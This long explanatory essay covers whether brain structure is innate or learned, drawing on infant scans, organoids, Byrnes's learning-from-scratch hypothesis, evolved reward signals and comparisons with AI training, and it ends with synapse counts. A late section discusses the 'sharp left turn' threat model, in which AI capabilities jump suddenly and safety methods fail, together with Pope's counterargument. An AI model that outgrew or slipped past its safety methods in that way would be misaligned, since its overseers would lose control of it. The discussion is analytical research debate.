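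The dataset may make it possible to separate the two explanations. Of the 130 two-month-olds originally scanned, 29 were premature, and the researchers scheduled scans by each baby's due date. A baby born six weeks early therefore had six more weeks of visual experience than a full-term baby scanned at the same stage of development. If categories come mainly from visual experience, they should be clearer in the premature babies. No one has yet compared the two groups, and many of the premature babies had spent time in intensive care, which would complicate the comparison. For now, the scans show that category information is present surprisingly early, which could reflect ready-made representations, fast learning guided by innate wiring, or some of each.

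### Long-range wiring and cortex with unusual input

The evidence for large-scale wiring is firmer. MRI can trace the major bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Cusack and colleagues report that in newborns these connections are already very similar to those in adults, down to some subtle differences between regions. Newborns also have networks of regions whose activity rises and falls together, including networks for hearing, vision, movement and the control of attention. Even in premature infants, touching different limbs activates different parts of the cortex.

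A scan at this scale cannot detect individual synapses, so it shows which regions can communicate but not what information they exchange. A fetus moves and touches itself, which could help to organise the brain's map of its body. Many of the fibres still lack myelin, the insulation that lets signals travel quickly. Much of it forms during the first year.

Changing a region's input tests more directly what its own circuits contribute. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. Many neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, and they formed a similar though less orderly map. In some ferrets, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain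 and used the normal side to train the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light then stimulated only the rewired side, the ferrets usually gave the response they had learned for lights.

This is strong evidence that different areas of a ferret's cortex share a general learning mechanism, and that an area's input largely determines what it becomes. The long-range wiring is also important, because it normally determines which input each area receives. The less orderly map suggests that the auditory cortex has some properties of its own that the new input could not change.

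In people born blind, the "visual" cortex similarly responds to sound, speech and touch, including the touch of Braille. It also seems to help with reading Braille, since people who had been blind from an early age made more mistakes when researchers briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses. Yet the new functions can resemble the usual ones. A region that responds to printed words in sighted readers responds to Braille in blind ones, probably because it has suitable connections to language areas. Like the ferret experiments, research on blindness therefore points to both a flexible learning mechanism and innate connections that influence what each region learns.

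### Activity before the eyes open

The visual system starts to organise itself before vision begins. In mice, ferrets and other mammals, cells in the retina fire spontaneously early in development, and each burst spreads to neighbouring cells in a wave. Axons carry these signals to the brain, where Hebbian plasticity strengthens synapses between cells that are active together.

A neuron in the brain might receive weak connections from three retinal cells, two of them neighbours and the third on the far side of the retina. A wave of activity reaches the two neighbours at almost the same moment, and their combined input makes the neuron fire, so both connections strengthen. The wave reaches the distant cell later. That cell cannot make the neuron fire by itself, so its connection weakens. After many waves, the neuron responds to one small patch of the retina. The two eyes produce their waves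 independently, so the same process also helps separate the left eye's connections from the right eye's.

The waves can also prepare the brain for more specific features of the world. In mice, shortly before the eyes open, the waves tend to travel in the same direction that the scene will later move across the retina when the animal runs forward. When researchers disrupted these waves, neurons in the midbrain were less selective for the direction of motion after the eyes opened.

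The genome specifies cells that generate suitable patterns of activity and a learning rule that responds to them, which takes less information than specifying each synapse. Engineers can similarly pretrain a network on synthetic patterns before giving it real data. In the brain, this activity refines the wiring and, for motion, produces something close to a ready-made representation. But the evidence comes from animals, and not every circuit needs such activity. In one experiment, fish developed normal swimming without it.

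### Brain tissue that has never had senses

Researchers can study human neurons without any sensory input by growing brain organoids in the laboratory. These are clumps of tissue, a few millimetres across, that grow from stem cells and organise themselves into some of the structures of a developing brain. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed eight human organoids on chips with thousands of electrodes and recorded the firing of individual neurons.

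The organoids produced bursts of activity that lasted a few hundred milliseconds, separated by quieter periods of up to several seconds. On average, about 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst. These neurons, which the researchers call a backbone, reached their peak firing rates in much the same order each time, while the others varied more. The order disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data while keeping each neuron's average firing rate and the overall size of each burst. Two drugs that together block excitatory signals between neurons eliminated the bursts and the sequences.

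Mouse organoids and slices of young mouse cortex had similar sequences. Flat cultures of mouse neurons had bursts but not similar sequences. Researchers make these cultures by separating the cells of the cortex and spreading them over a surface, which destroys their natural arrangement. The comparison suggests that the sequences depend on how the tissue assembles itself in three dimensions, and not just on having enough connected neurons. The slices are weaker evidence about innate structure than the organoids, because the mice had already had some experience. At least one slice came from a 13-day-old mouse, and mice that age have begun to explore with their whiskers.

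Van der Molen and colleagues conclude that development, rather than experience, establishes the architecture behind these sequences. This is a reasonable reading of the organoid data. UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes considerably further and suggests that the brain is preconfigured with instructions for navigating and interacting with the world. The experiment did not test this. An organoid has no eyes or muscles, so its sequences cannot refer to anything in the world, and a repeated order of firing is an instruction only if some other part of the brain uses it.

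Animal studies give the idea some support. In the third week after birth, the hippocampus of a mouse or rat produces sequences similar to those that later occur when the animal runs along a track, and more experience during that week does not improve them. A developing brain may therefore start with a stock of sequences that do not yet represent particular places, and then learn to associate them with places.

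Organoids only partly resemble a baby's brain. According to *Old enough to be a model?* (2026), most methods of growing them produce neurons whose gene activity resembles that of fetal cortex in the second trimester, months before birth. An isolated organoid also lacks most of the long-range wiring that scans find in newborns. But it can show how much local organisation arises from the cells themselves. In *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* (2026), organoids modelled on two parts of the mouse forebrain developed different kinds of network with no outside input. The networks with more of one type of inhibitory neuron had more distinct modules. This fits the idea that a genome can shape a network by specifying cell types and the rules by which they connect, but it doesn't show whether the genome also supplies ready-made knowledge.

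### Why human infants are helpless for so long

A foal can walk on the day it is born, while a human baby needs about a year. The usual explanation is that human babies are born early. Walking upright limits the width of the pelvis and human heads are large, so on this account birth has to happen while the brain is still immature. In a related theory, the limit is the energy a mother can supply to a growing fetus.

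Cusack and colleagues argue that comparisons with other animals do not support this explanation. They draw on a model of 271 events in brain development, such as the formation of neurons in a particular region, across 18 species of mammal. The events happen in a similar order in every species, but birth comes at very different points in the sequence, and relatively late in humans. Most parts of a newborn human's brain have already formed their neurons and long-range fibres, whereas in mice much of this happens after birth.

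They propose instead that infants spend the helpless period learning what machine-learning researchers call a foundation model. Engineers pretrain such a model without labels or rewards, usually by having it predict parts of its data from other parts. The model develops general representations that make it much faster to train on particular tasks later. Infants are in a somewhat similar position, because they know too few words to learn from labels and can do too little to learn much from the results of their actions, but they receive a constant stream of sights, sounds and touch. Cusack and colleagues suggest that the infant brain first learns the patterns in this stream and only later connects them to speech and movement.

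The scans of two-month-olds fit this proposal fairly well. Their ventral cortex distinguished animate from inanimate things, yet infants' looking behaviour does not show this distinction until about ten months. A version of AlexNet trained without labels matched the babies' brains about as well as one trained with labels. Cusack also led the infant study, so the support is not entirely independent. The proposal could also explain the long helplessness of young mammals, which Shuvaev and colleagues' evolutionary model could not.

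But an animal can learn general representations without being helpless. A foal learns from what it sees while it walks around, and a human brainstem could in principle control simple walking while the cortex was still learning. Cusack and colleagues respond with an example from robotics-style simulations. An agent trained on one movement task usually needs complete retraining for another, while an agent that first watches without acting can adapt to many tasks. The example shows that a passive stage can be useful, but not that an infant would learn less if it could move.

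Slow motor development also has more specific explanations. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that walking on two legs is unusual among primates and that the human brain grows a great deal in the first two years. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* proposes that the delay has a social function, because infants who cannot explore for themselves have to learn first about the faces, voices and signals of the people who look after them.

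Vision is a further problem for the foundation-model proposal, because macaques have a much shorter helpless period than humans, yet their visual representations appear quite similar to ours. Cusack and colleagues predict that closer comparison will find features in human visual cortex that support specifically human skills and that species with shorter helpless periods lack.

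## Did evolution supply weights, an architecture or goals for learning?

The evidence from newborns is compatible with very different theories of what the genome provides. Evolution might have set the strengths of many connections, so that parts of the brain work before any experience, like an artificial network that starts with trained weights. It might instead have supplied mainly an architecture and learning rules. Or it might mainly have supplied goals, in the form of rewards and other teaching signals that determine what a flexible learner becomes good at. Most researchers in this debate think evolution supplied some of each but disagree about the proportions, especially in the cortex.

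### Innate behaviour and innate concepts

Zador emphasises innate circuits the most. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Many animals also function well within roughly one to twelve days of birth. Zador doubts that even learning algorithms far better than today's could work so quickly, and he concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. He thinks innate circuits also provide a scaffold that makes learning fast when animals do need to learn. For example, a child might be born with circuits suited to language and then learn the words and grammar of a particular language.

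The fostering experiment shows that genes account for the difference between the burrows, but it does not show what the genes supply. They might specify the digging movements, which would require connections of roughly the right strength. Or they might make a mouse satisfied only with a long tunnel, and the mouse would then have to learn how to dig one. Byrnes has a related complaint, that Zador's paper discusses the brain as a whole and does not consider that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn.

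Nativists in psychology make a bolder claim about humans, that some concepts are innate. The best-known version is the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has developed since the 1980s. According to this theory, infants have several separate systems, each of which represents one kind of thing, such as objects, agents, numbers or places. The object system represents objects as things that hold together, move along continuous paths and affect other objects only by touching them. The number system is approximate. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

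Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things, since they tend to look longer at something new or unexpected. Spelke and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the infants had lost interest, they looked longer at two separate pieces of rod than at a complete one, which suggests that they had assumed the ends were connected. When other researchers showed newborns a similar display, the newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen only two pieces. In later experiments with a different kind of motion, newborns could connect the pieces, so their poor eyesight may explain the earlier failure.

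These experiments show that infants make sensible assumptions about objects at an early age. They could be born with a representation of objects, or they could have an inductive bias that makes one very easy to learn. The untrained networks described earlier are a reason for caution about number in particular, because they had a rough sensitivity to it that nobody had built in.

### A brain that mostly learns from scratch

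In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes takes almost the opposite position to the nativists. He proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch, producing no useful output at first. He calls this part the learning subsystem. It includes the whole cortex, in which he counts the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions. Together these make up about 80% of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, adds about 10%.

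The rest is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, body temperature and other basic functions. Byrnes calls this the steering subsystem. He thinks it works from birth, controls innate reactions, and sends the learning subsystem the signals it learns from. He previously estimated the learning share at 96%, but lowered it in 2024 after deciding that the thalamus and the pallidum, two structures deep in the brain, did not clearly belong. Both figures measure the space the learning regions occupy, not how much of the brain's innate information they contain.

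The hypothesis allows for innate structure in the cortex. Byrnes expects the genome to specify the cortex's large-scale wiring, its rules for learning and for turning incoming signals into outputs, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. He says that the cortex could have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch. A convolutional network with random initial weights also learns from scratch, even though its architecture is built in. Of the six places for built-in information described at the start, the hypothesis excludes only useful initial weights, and only in the learning subsystem.

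It is also compatible with much innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird could practise until its brainstem recognised its song as good, and every member of the species might learn much the same song without ever hearing another bird. The song would be innate in the usual sense, even though the part of the brain that produces it had learned from scratch.

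Byrnes accepts that the steering subsystem can change. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus, for example, makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won several fights. He compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores one number for one purpose, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts many values that can represent almost anything.

### Does a uniform cortex have to learn from scratch?

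One of Byrnes's main arguments depends on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Adult cortex handles vision, movement, language and planning, and if the algorithm is the same everywhere, the differences between areas have to come from the inputs each one receives and the signals that train it. Byrnes points out that engineers can train transformers to produce text, images, music or robot commands. He cannot see how a uniform cortex could do such different things without learning them. The ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process visual signals fit this argument well.

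The structure of the cortex varies from area to area. Most areas have six layers of cells and some have three, and the thickness of the layers and the shapes of the neurons also differ. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm. In support, he notes that the cortex changes gradually from three layers to six. Two unrelated algorithms would probably not have working versions at every point between them, whereas engineers can gradually shrink part of an artificial network to nothing and still have a network that learns.

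If the cortex is uniform in this sense, it is more plausible that it learns from scratch, but this is not proven. Two networks can have the same architecture and learning rule even though one has trained weights and the other has random ones. Anatomists who compare areas of cortex would not easily see such a difference, because it lies in the strengths of individual synapses. The genome could not set those strengths one by one, but it could set them by rule, as the artificial genomes described earlier did.

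In the comments on Byrnes's article, one reader asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start. Edges have been part of every visual scene since eyes first evolved, so an animal would benefit from neurons that could already detect them. The reader added that neurons in the visual cortex prefer edges at particular angles even when researchers have kept the animal's eyelids closed until the experiment. Byrnes asked whether this was still true without the retinal waves that occur before the eyes open. The reader replied that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the cortex.

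This exchange shows how easy it is to confuse whether an ability is innate with whether it was learned. If waves train the visual cortex before the eyes open, its preference for edges counts as innate, but the cortex could still have learned it from scratch, with the waves as training data. Byrnes explicitly allows for this. Evidence of early abilities therefore can't easily refute his hypothesis, because an animal could nearly always have learned from some internal activity. A better test would be to silence the cortex throughout development and see whether it did anything useful as soon as activity returned. Fish in the experiment mentioned earlier could still swim after this kind of treatment, but a fish doesn't need a cortex to swim.

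The reader's deeper objection was that a brain, unlike an artificial network, has no definite moment of initialisation after which training begins. Its neurons are already active while they are still moving into place and forming and losing synapses. Whether a given change counts as construction of the cortex or as learning may therefore be partly a matter of definition.

Byrnes has another argument that does not depend on uniformity. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, about 50 billion tiny neurons that each combine a few incoming signals. Byrnes thinks that which nearby signals each cell receives is random. A useful combination would then appear in a different cell in each individual, so the genome could not specify in advance how strongly the next neuron should respond to that cell. That strength would have to be learned, even if an animal would benefit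 from having it set at birth. Genetically identical fruit flies do have different connections in a comparable structure, the mushroom body.

The argument is most convincing for the cerebellum and the mushroom body. Many areas of cortex also have granule cells, in the layer that receives most of the input, but the reader objected that their connections to the layers above are not random. Neighbouring cells in the input layer also have similar properties, because the cortex contains orderly maps. A neuron in the layer above would receive a fairly predictable signal whichever of those neighbouring cells it connected to, and evolution could make use of that.

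Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having used the hypothesis to explain many facts about the brain and psychology without reaching a dead end. That is a reason to take it seriously, but a flexible theory can fit many facts, and the explanations are mostly his own. Some researchers who model the brain with networks, such as Randall O'Reilly, support the hypothesis. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum to oppose it. He also says that few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

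### Where the brain's cell types are

If the steering subsystem contains many separate innate circuits, it might need more kinds of neuron than the learning subsystem. Researchers can now check this by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells. Atlases of the mouse brain published in 2023 sorted its cells into thousands of types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the results. Most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum have the most types. Different areas of cortex contain largely the same types, with modest local variations. This surprised some neuroscientists, who had expected as many as 1,000 types in the cortex alone, based on earlier work.

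Chen and Macosko explain the pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. A general learning algorithm can store more if it has more copies of the same parts, just as a language model can have more weights without any new code. Innate reactions need their own circuits. To swallow, for instance, an animal has to contract dozens of muscles in the right order, and the brainstem circuit that controls them also has to coordinate swallowing with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. Chen and Macosko propose that in the steering subsystem the number of cell types rises faster than the number of neurons, while in the learning subsystem it rises much more slowly than the number of neurons.

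This could help explain how the human cortex grew so quickly. It became about twice the size of a chimpanzee's in roughly six million years, apparently because the cells that produce neurons divided more, with few new cell types. Such a change needs little new genetic information.

The proposal is not independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. The cell counts do not depend on his theory, and they fit it fairly well. The retina also fits, since it has dozens of cell types and well-understood innate circuits. The thalamus fits less well. It has many cell types, but Chen and Macosko do not include it in the steering subsystem, and Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to take part in the cortex's learning algorithm.

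Cell types also reveal little about initial weights. Neurons of one type can have quite specific connections, as the axons that run from the eye to the midbrain do, so a cortex with few types could still start with useful weights. Many types in the hypothalamus and brainstem may exist to control breathing, hormones or body temperature without guiding learning in the cortex. The atlases are good evidence that evolution put a lot of specific information into these regions, but they do not show how much of it consists of goals for learning.

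### Evolved rewards and loss functions

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks that training signals may be the most important thing evolution supplied. In 2016, he proposed with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording that evolution gave the brain many loss functions, which train different parts of the cortex. In a later essay in Asterisk, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less. Pretraining a language model uses one simple loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token. Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025 that the brain may have many losses for different areas and stages of development.

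An animal could not learn from rewards for survival or reproduction alone, because these rewards come too late or not at all. Evolution therefore had to reward things that usually lead to survival or reproduction, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. These rewards can differ between species with similar brain regions for learning. According to Asterisk, this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn to deceive one another.

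A brain can also use simple signals to learn things that the genome does not describe. Marblestone gives the example of a 2012 computer model of how infants might learn about hands and eyes. The model starts with a crude detector for events in which one thing sets another in motion. The mover is usually a hand, so the detector gives the model labeled examples from which to learn what hands look like. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the model can then use a face detector and the position of the hand to learn where a person is looking. The only innate knowledge it needs is the two detectors and the assumption that links them.

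Some of the best biological evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises the song of an older one and then practises thousands of times. Dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to or further from the memorised song than expected. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the circuit suppresses these error signals. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and the social situation as well as the sound. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, so even a small brain can have many separate teaching signals.

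In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions can produce thirst, itching, nausea or a state like loneliness, as Chen and Macosko describe. There is less evidence about how such signals shape what the human cortex learns. Marblestone says that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated and that testing them properly might take large brain-mapping projects.

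The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubts that rewards explain much of human intelligence. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued in October 2025 that people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and very little for solving problems. If he is right, this would rule out only part of Marblestone's proposal, because a signal that labels a hand or directs a baby's attention to a face can teach the brain without rewarding any action.

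Encoding a goal takes little genetic information. A rule that makes sweet food rewarding can influence years of learning and change a huge number of synapses. Specifying those synapses directly would take far more of the genome, and the resulting wiring would be useless to an animal whose food was in an unfamiliar place.

### Which stage of machine learning does evolution resemble?

If innate structure consists mainly of learning rules, architecture and goals, the genome is more like the code for a training run than like a trained model. But AI researchers often compare evolution to pretraining. Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution" in the October 2025 interview. He gave the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes, an ability evolution must have built in. Developers cannot repeat evolution, but they can train a model to imitate internet documents, which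 also produces a starting point with a lot of built-in ability.

Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through the genome, whereas pretraining passes on the weights themselves. In his view, evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge. He put the genome at three gigabytes, or roughly one byte per base pair. Its actual capacity is about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his objection.

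Karpathy largely agreed, but he distinguished between two things that pretraining produces, knowledge of facts and general-purpose circuits. Only the circuits resemble what Patel thinks evolution provides. They include the circuits for in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Karpathy suspects that models would be better at unfamiliar problems if developers could remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits.

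The table compares the processes by what each selects for and what it passes on. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each weight change.

| Process | What it selects for | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Survival and reproduction, after development and learning | A genome of at most 750 megabytes, with no learned weights |
| Pretraining | Accurate prediction of training data | All the trained weights |
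| Search over architectures and hyperparameters | Performance after training | A short description of the design, with no trained weights |
| Meta-learning of starting weights | Performance after brief training on a new task | All the starting weights |

A search over architectures and hyperparameters comes closest to evolution in what it passes on. The search trains each candidate network, records how well it did and discards its weights, so the next candidate inherits only a design. The main difference in content is that a genome contains much more than the few settings in a typical search. It also specifies rewards, reflexes and a variety of cell types.

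Meta-learning comes closer in its purpose. In Zador's account, the outer loop adjusts learning mechanisms so that an animal can learn certain things very quickly, and researchers describe meta-learning the same way. But most methods pass on a full set of starting weights, which can contain ready-made features as well as an ability to learn quickly. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, mentions a well-known example, a popular method that trains a network briefly on each new task before evaluating its starting weights. Other researchers later removed almost all of that brief training and got about the same performance, so the starting weights had apparently supplied useful features more than an ability to learn quickly.

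Evolution is therefore most like meta-learning in which each generation can pass on only a short design. In the two closest experiments described earlier, Shuvaev and colleagues used a small genome but selected for performance before learning, while Midler and Vazquez selected for performance after learning but had no genomic bottleneck. An experiment with both a small genome and selection after learning would model evolution better, and might show whether the bottleneck favours good inductive biases.

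Zador avoids having to match evolution to one stage of training by suggesting that what engineers call supervised learning could just as accurately be called "supervised evolution", because training has to do the work of both evolution and learning. But the name obscures an important difference, because a training run adjusts the same weights throughout, whereas evolution had to start again with every birth and could keep only what fitted into the genome.

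Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar view in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because language models start with random weights while the brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He placed in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. These placements describe the speed and scope of each process better than how it stores what it has learned.

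The two kinds of learning in a language model differ enormously in storage. Patel calculated that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token it saw in training. When the same model reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary data for each token, or some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the temporary data to working memory. (The comparison is about storage space, not useful knowledge, since much of the temporary data is probably redundant.)

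None of these analogies fits the whole brain. Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because it implies that the cortex can do useful things from the start. A brainstem that can already control breathing and swallowing is more like a trained network, although its wiring had to grow from a compact description. For the cortex, evolution is better compared to a search for a good design, though activity before birth may give the cortex some useful weights before the senses provide any data.

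### How can a genome aim rewards at learned concepts?

Learning from scratch creates a puzzle that interests researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A genome can easily make some smells rewarding, because it can specify a connection between the relevant sensors and the neurons that signal reward. But people also care about friendship, status and the opinions of colleagues. If the cortex learns these concepts during life, different neurons will represent them in different people, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons to connect to reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that human values are inaccessible to the genome for this reason.

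Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, described the same puzzle to Patel in November 2025. He considered whether evolution could attach a reward to a fixed location in the cortex, since most people's brain regions are in similar places. He rejected the idea because when people have half of their brain removed in childhood, all the usual regions move to the remaining half. Patel added that people born blind, whose visual cortex serves other senses, presumably still want others to like them.

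According to Asterisk, Byrnes's answer is that the brain learns the connection. He proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for laughing or for running away. At first it receives input from many neurons whose meaning is unknown. Connections from neurons that help it predict the signal grow stronger, and the others weaken. Eventually the circuit responds to learned concepts, and the steering subsystem can use its predictions without representing those concepts itself.

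Laughter is his best-developed example. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns to predict this reaction, first from tickling and peekaboo and later from more abstract situations, such as an awkward remark among friends. The account requires only simple innate triggers, so it fits the limits of the genome. Researchers have found circuits for laughter-like calls in rats, but Thought Assessors are still hypothetical.

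Engineers would face a similar problem with an AI system that learns its concepts from scratch. They might want it to care about curing Alzheimer's disease, but they cannot write a reward that refers to that concept before the system has learned it, and they may not be able to find the concept in the system afterwards. Byrnes hopes that understanding how the brain solves this problem would help engineers solve it too. That depends on future AI systems having an architecture like the brain's, which he expects but many AI researchers do not.

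### Does human evolution predict sudden jumps in AI?

Some alignment researchers use evolution to argue that AI could take a "sharp left turn", in which systems suddenly become much more capable across many areas and existing safety methods stop working. Evolution changed the human brain slowly, but human abilities then increased extremely fast. They argue that training could likewise produce an AI that starts to learn in its own way and soon improves faster than training could improve it.

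Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the jump in human capabilities had a special cause, which was that culture let humans pass some of their learning to their children. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass on. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. The exact figure means little, because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. But the general point is sound, since a huge amount of learning was being lost before culture could pass it on.

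AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep its weights, so they do not waste learning on that scale. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it did not need to train many full-sized versions and discard them. Pope concludes that a new AI system would have no comparable store of lost learning to unlock, and that human evolution is therefore no evidence for a sudden jump.

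One reply is that current AI does have a bottleneck of this kind. Karpathy complained in the October 2025 interview that people could not tell a model something and expect it to remember. What a model learns from a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends, much as an animal's knowledge disappears when the animal dies. If developers found a way to retain and combine what millions of copies learn in use, AI systems could gain something like culture. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a company with an AI that learned continually could have a copy learn every job in the economy. Sutskever found the argument valid but expected companies to specialise instead.

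Another objection is that Pope's argument is about how developers train models now. Byrnes does not think today's language models will reach human-level general intelligence, and he expects researchers to turn to systems that keep learning while they operate, as the brain does. Pope's argument would have to be made again for such systems.

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, for instance if AI contributed more to AI research than people do, or gathered its own training data. He argues that researchers should judge these possibilities by experiments on existing AI, because such improvements would work differently from the change that culture brought to humans. He expects the resulting jumps to be smaller and easier to manage. That forecast needs separate evidence, because showing that evolution is a poor guide to AI removes one reason to expect a sudden jump but gives no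 reason to expect gradual progress.

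## How many adjustable parameters does the brain have compared with a large AI model?

Zador multiplied two round numbers to get his figure of 10¹⁴ connections in the human brain. Anatomists' measurements suggest a slightly higher total of about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Most of these are in the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, although most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. If each synapse counts as one parameter, which is a disputed assumption, the brain has about 150 times as many parameters as a trillion-parameter model.

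### Counting synapses in the neocortex

Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003), in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, examined the brains of five men who had died at an average age of about 22. They estimated the total number of synapses by estimating how densely synapses fill the tissue and multiplying by its volume. They took small blocks from random positions in each lobe, cut them into slices less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, and photographed neighbouring slices with an electron microscope. They counted a synapse only if it appeared in one slice and not in the next, because large synapses extend through more slices than small ones and would otherwise be more likely to be counted.

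After a correction for shrinkage, the density was about 0.28 synapses per cubic micrometre. The average neocortex had a volume of 590 cubic centimetres, or 5.9 × 10¹⁴ cubic micrometres, which gives

0.28 × 5.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.65 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

The five brains had between 130 and 193 trillion synapses. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives an average of 164 trillion for five young men, but these were probably the same brains, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The researchers based all these estimates on a count of just 1,440 synapses, and they put the sampling error for a single brain at about 14%. Figures for individual lobes are less reliable. In the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, four brains had 11 to 15 trillion synapses and the fifth had 55 trillion.

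Tang and colleagues then divided each total by the number of neurons and got an average of 6,940 synapses per neuron. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives about 23 billion neocortical neurons for men and 19 billion for women, with a range of 14.7 to 32 billion across individuals. Multiplying 21 billion, the midpoint between the figures for men and women, by 6,940 gives 1.46 × 10¹⁴ synapses. This is close to the 0.15 quadrillion (1.5 × 10¹⁴) in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), which many later writers quote. The calculation assumes that women have as many synapses per neuron as the five men Tang and colleagues studied.

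Other researchers have counted fewer neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cerebral cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. A lower neuron count would not change Tang and colleagues' total of 165 trillion synapses, because they measured the density of synapses directly. If the neocortex has only 16 billion neurons, it has about 10,300 synapses per neuron instead of 7,000.

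### Many neurons but few synapses in the cerebellum

The usual figure for the whole brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from only four male brains, a sample compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five women's brains and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference, though the women were older on average and their brains were lighter.

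About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, according to *Modulation, Plasticity and Pathophysiology of the Parallel Fiber-Purkinje Cell Synapse*. Walløe and colleagues report that another counting method gave 109 billion granule cells in the cerebellum alone, more than the first method's total for the whole brain.

However, each granule cell receives only four or five excitatory synapses, according to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, so all of them together receive about 0.3 to 0.5 trillion. Granule cells form far more synapses onto Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex.

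Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, reconstructed five human Purkinje cells and studied their spines, small protrusions that usually carry a synapse. The branches that receive signals totalled 63,645 micrometres per cell on average, with about 6.8 spines per micrometre. That gives about 430,000 spines per cell, and Busch and Hansel give a range of 400,000 to 600,000. They also suggest that a cell may receive up to a million inputs, partly because some human spines have several swellings that might each hold a synapse. Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, reject the million figure and estimate about 360,000 spines, 93% of them with a synapse, a percentage that comes from mice.

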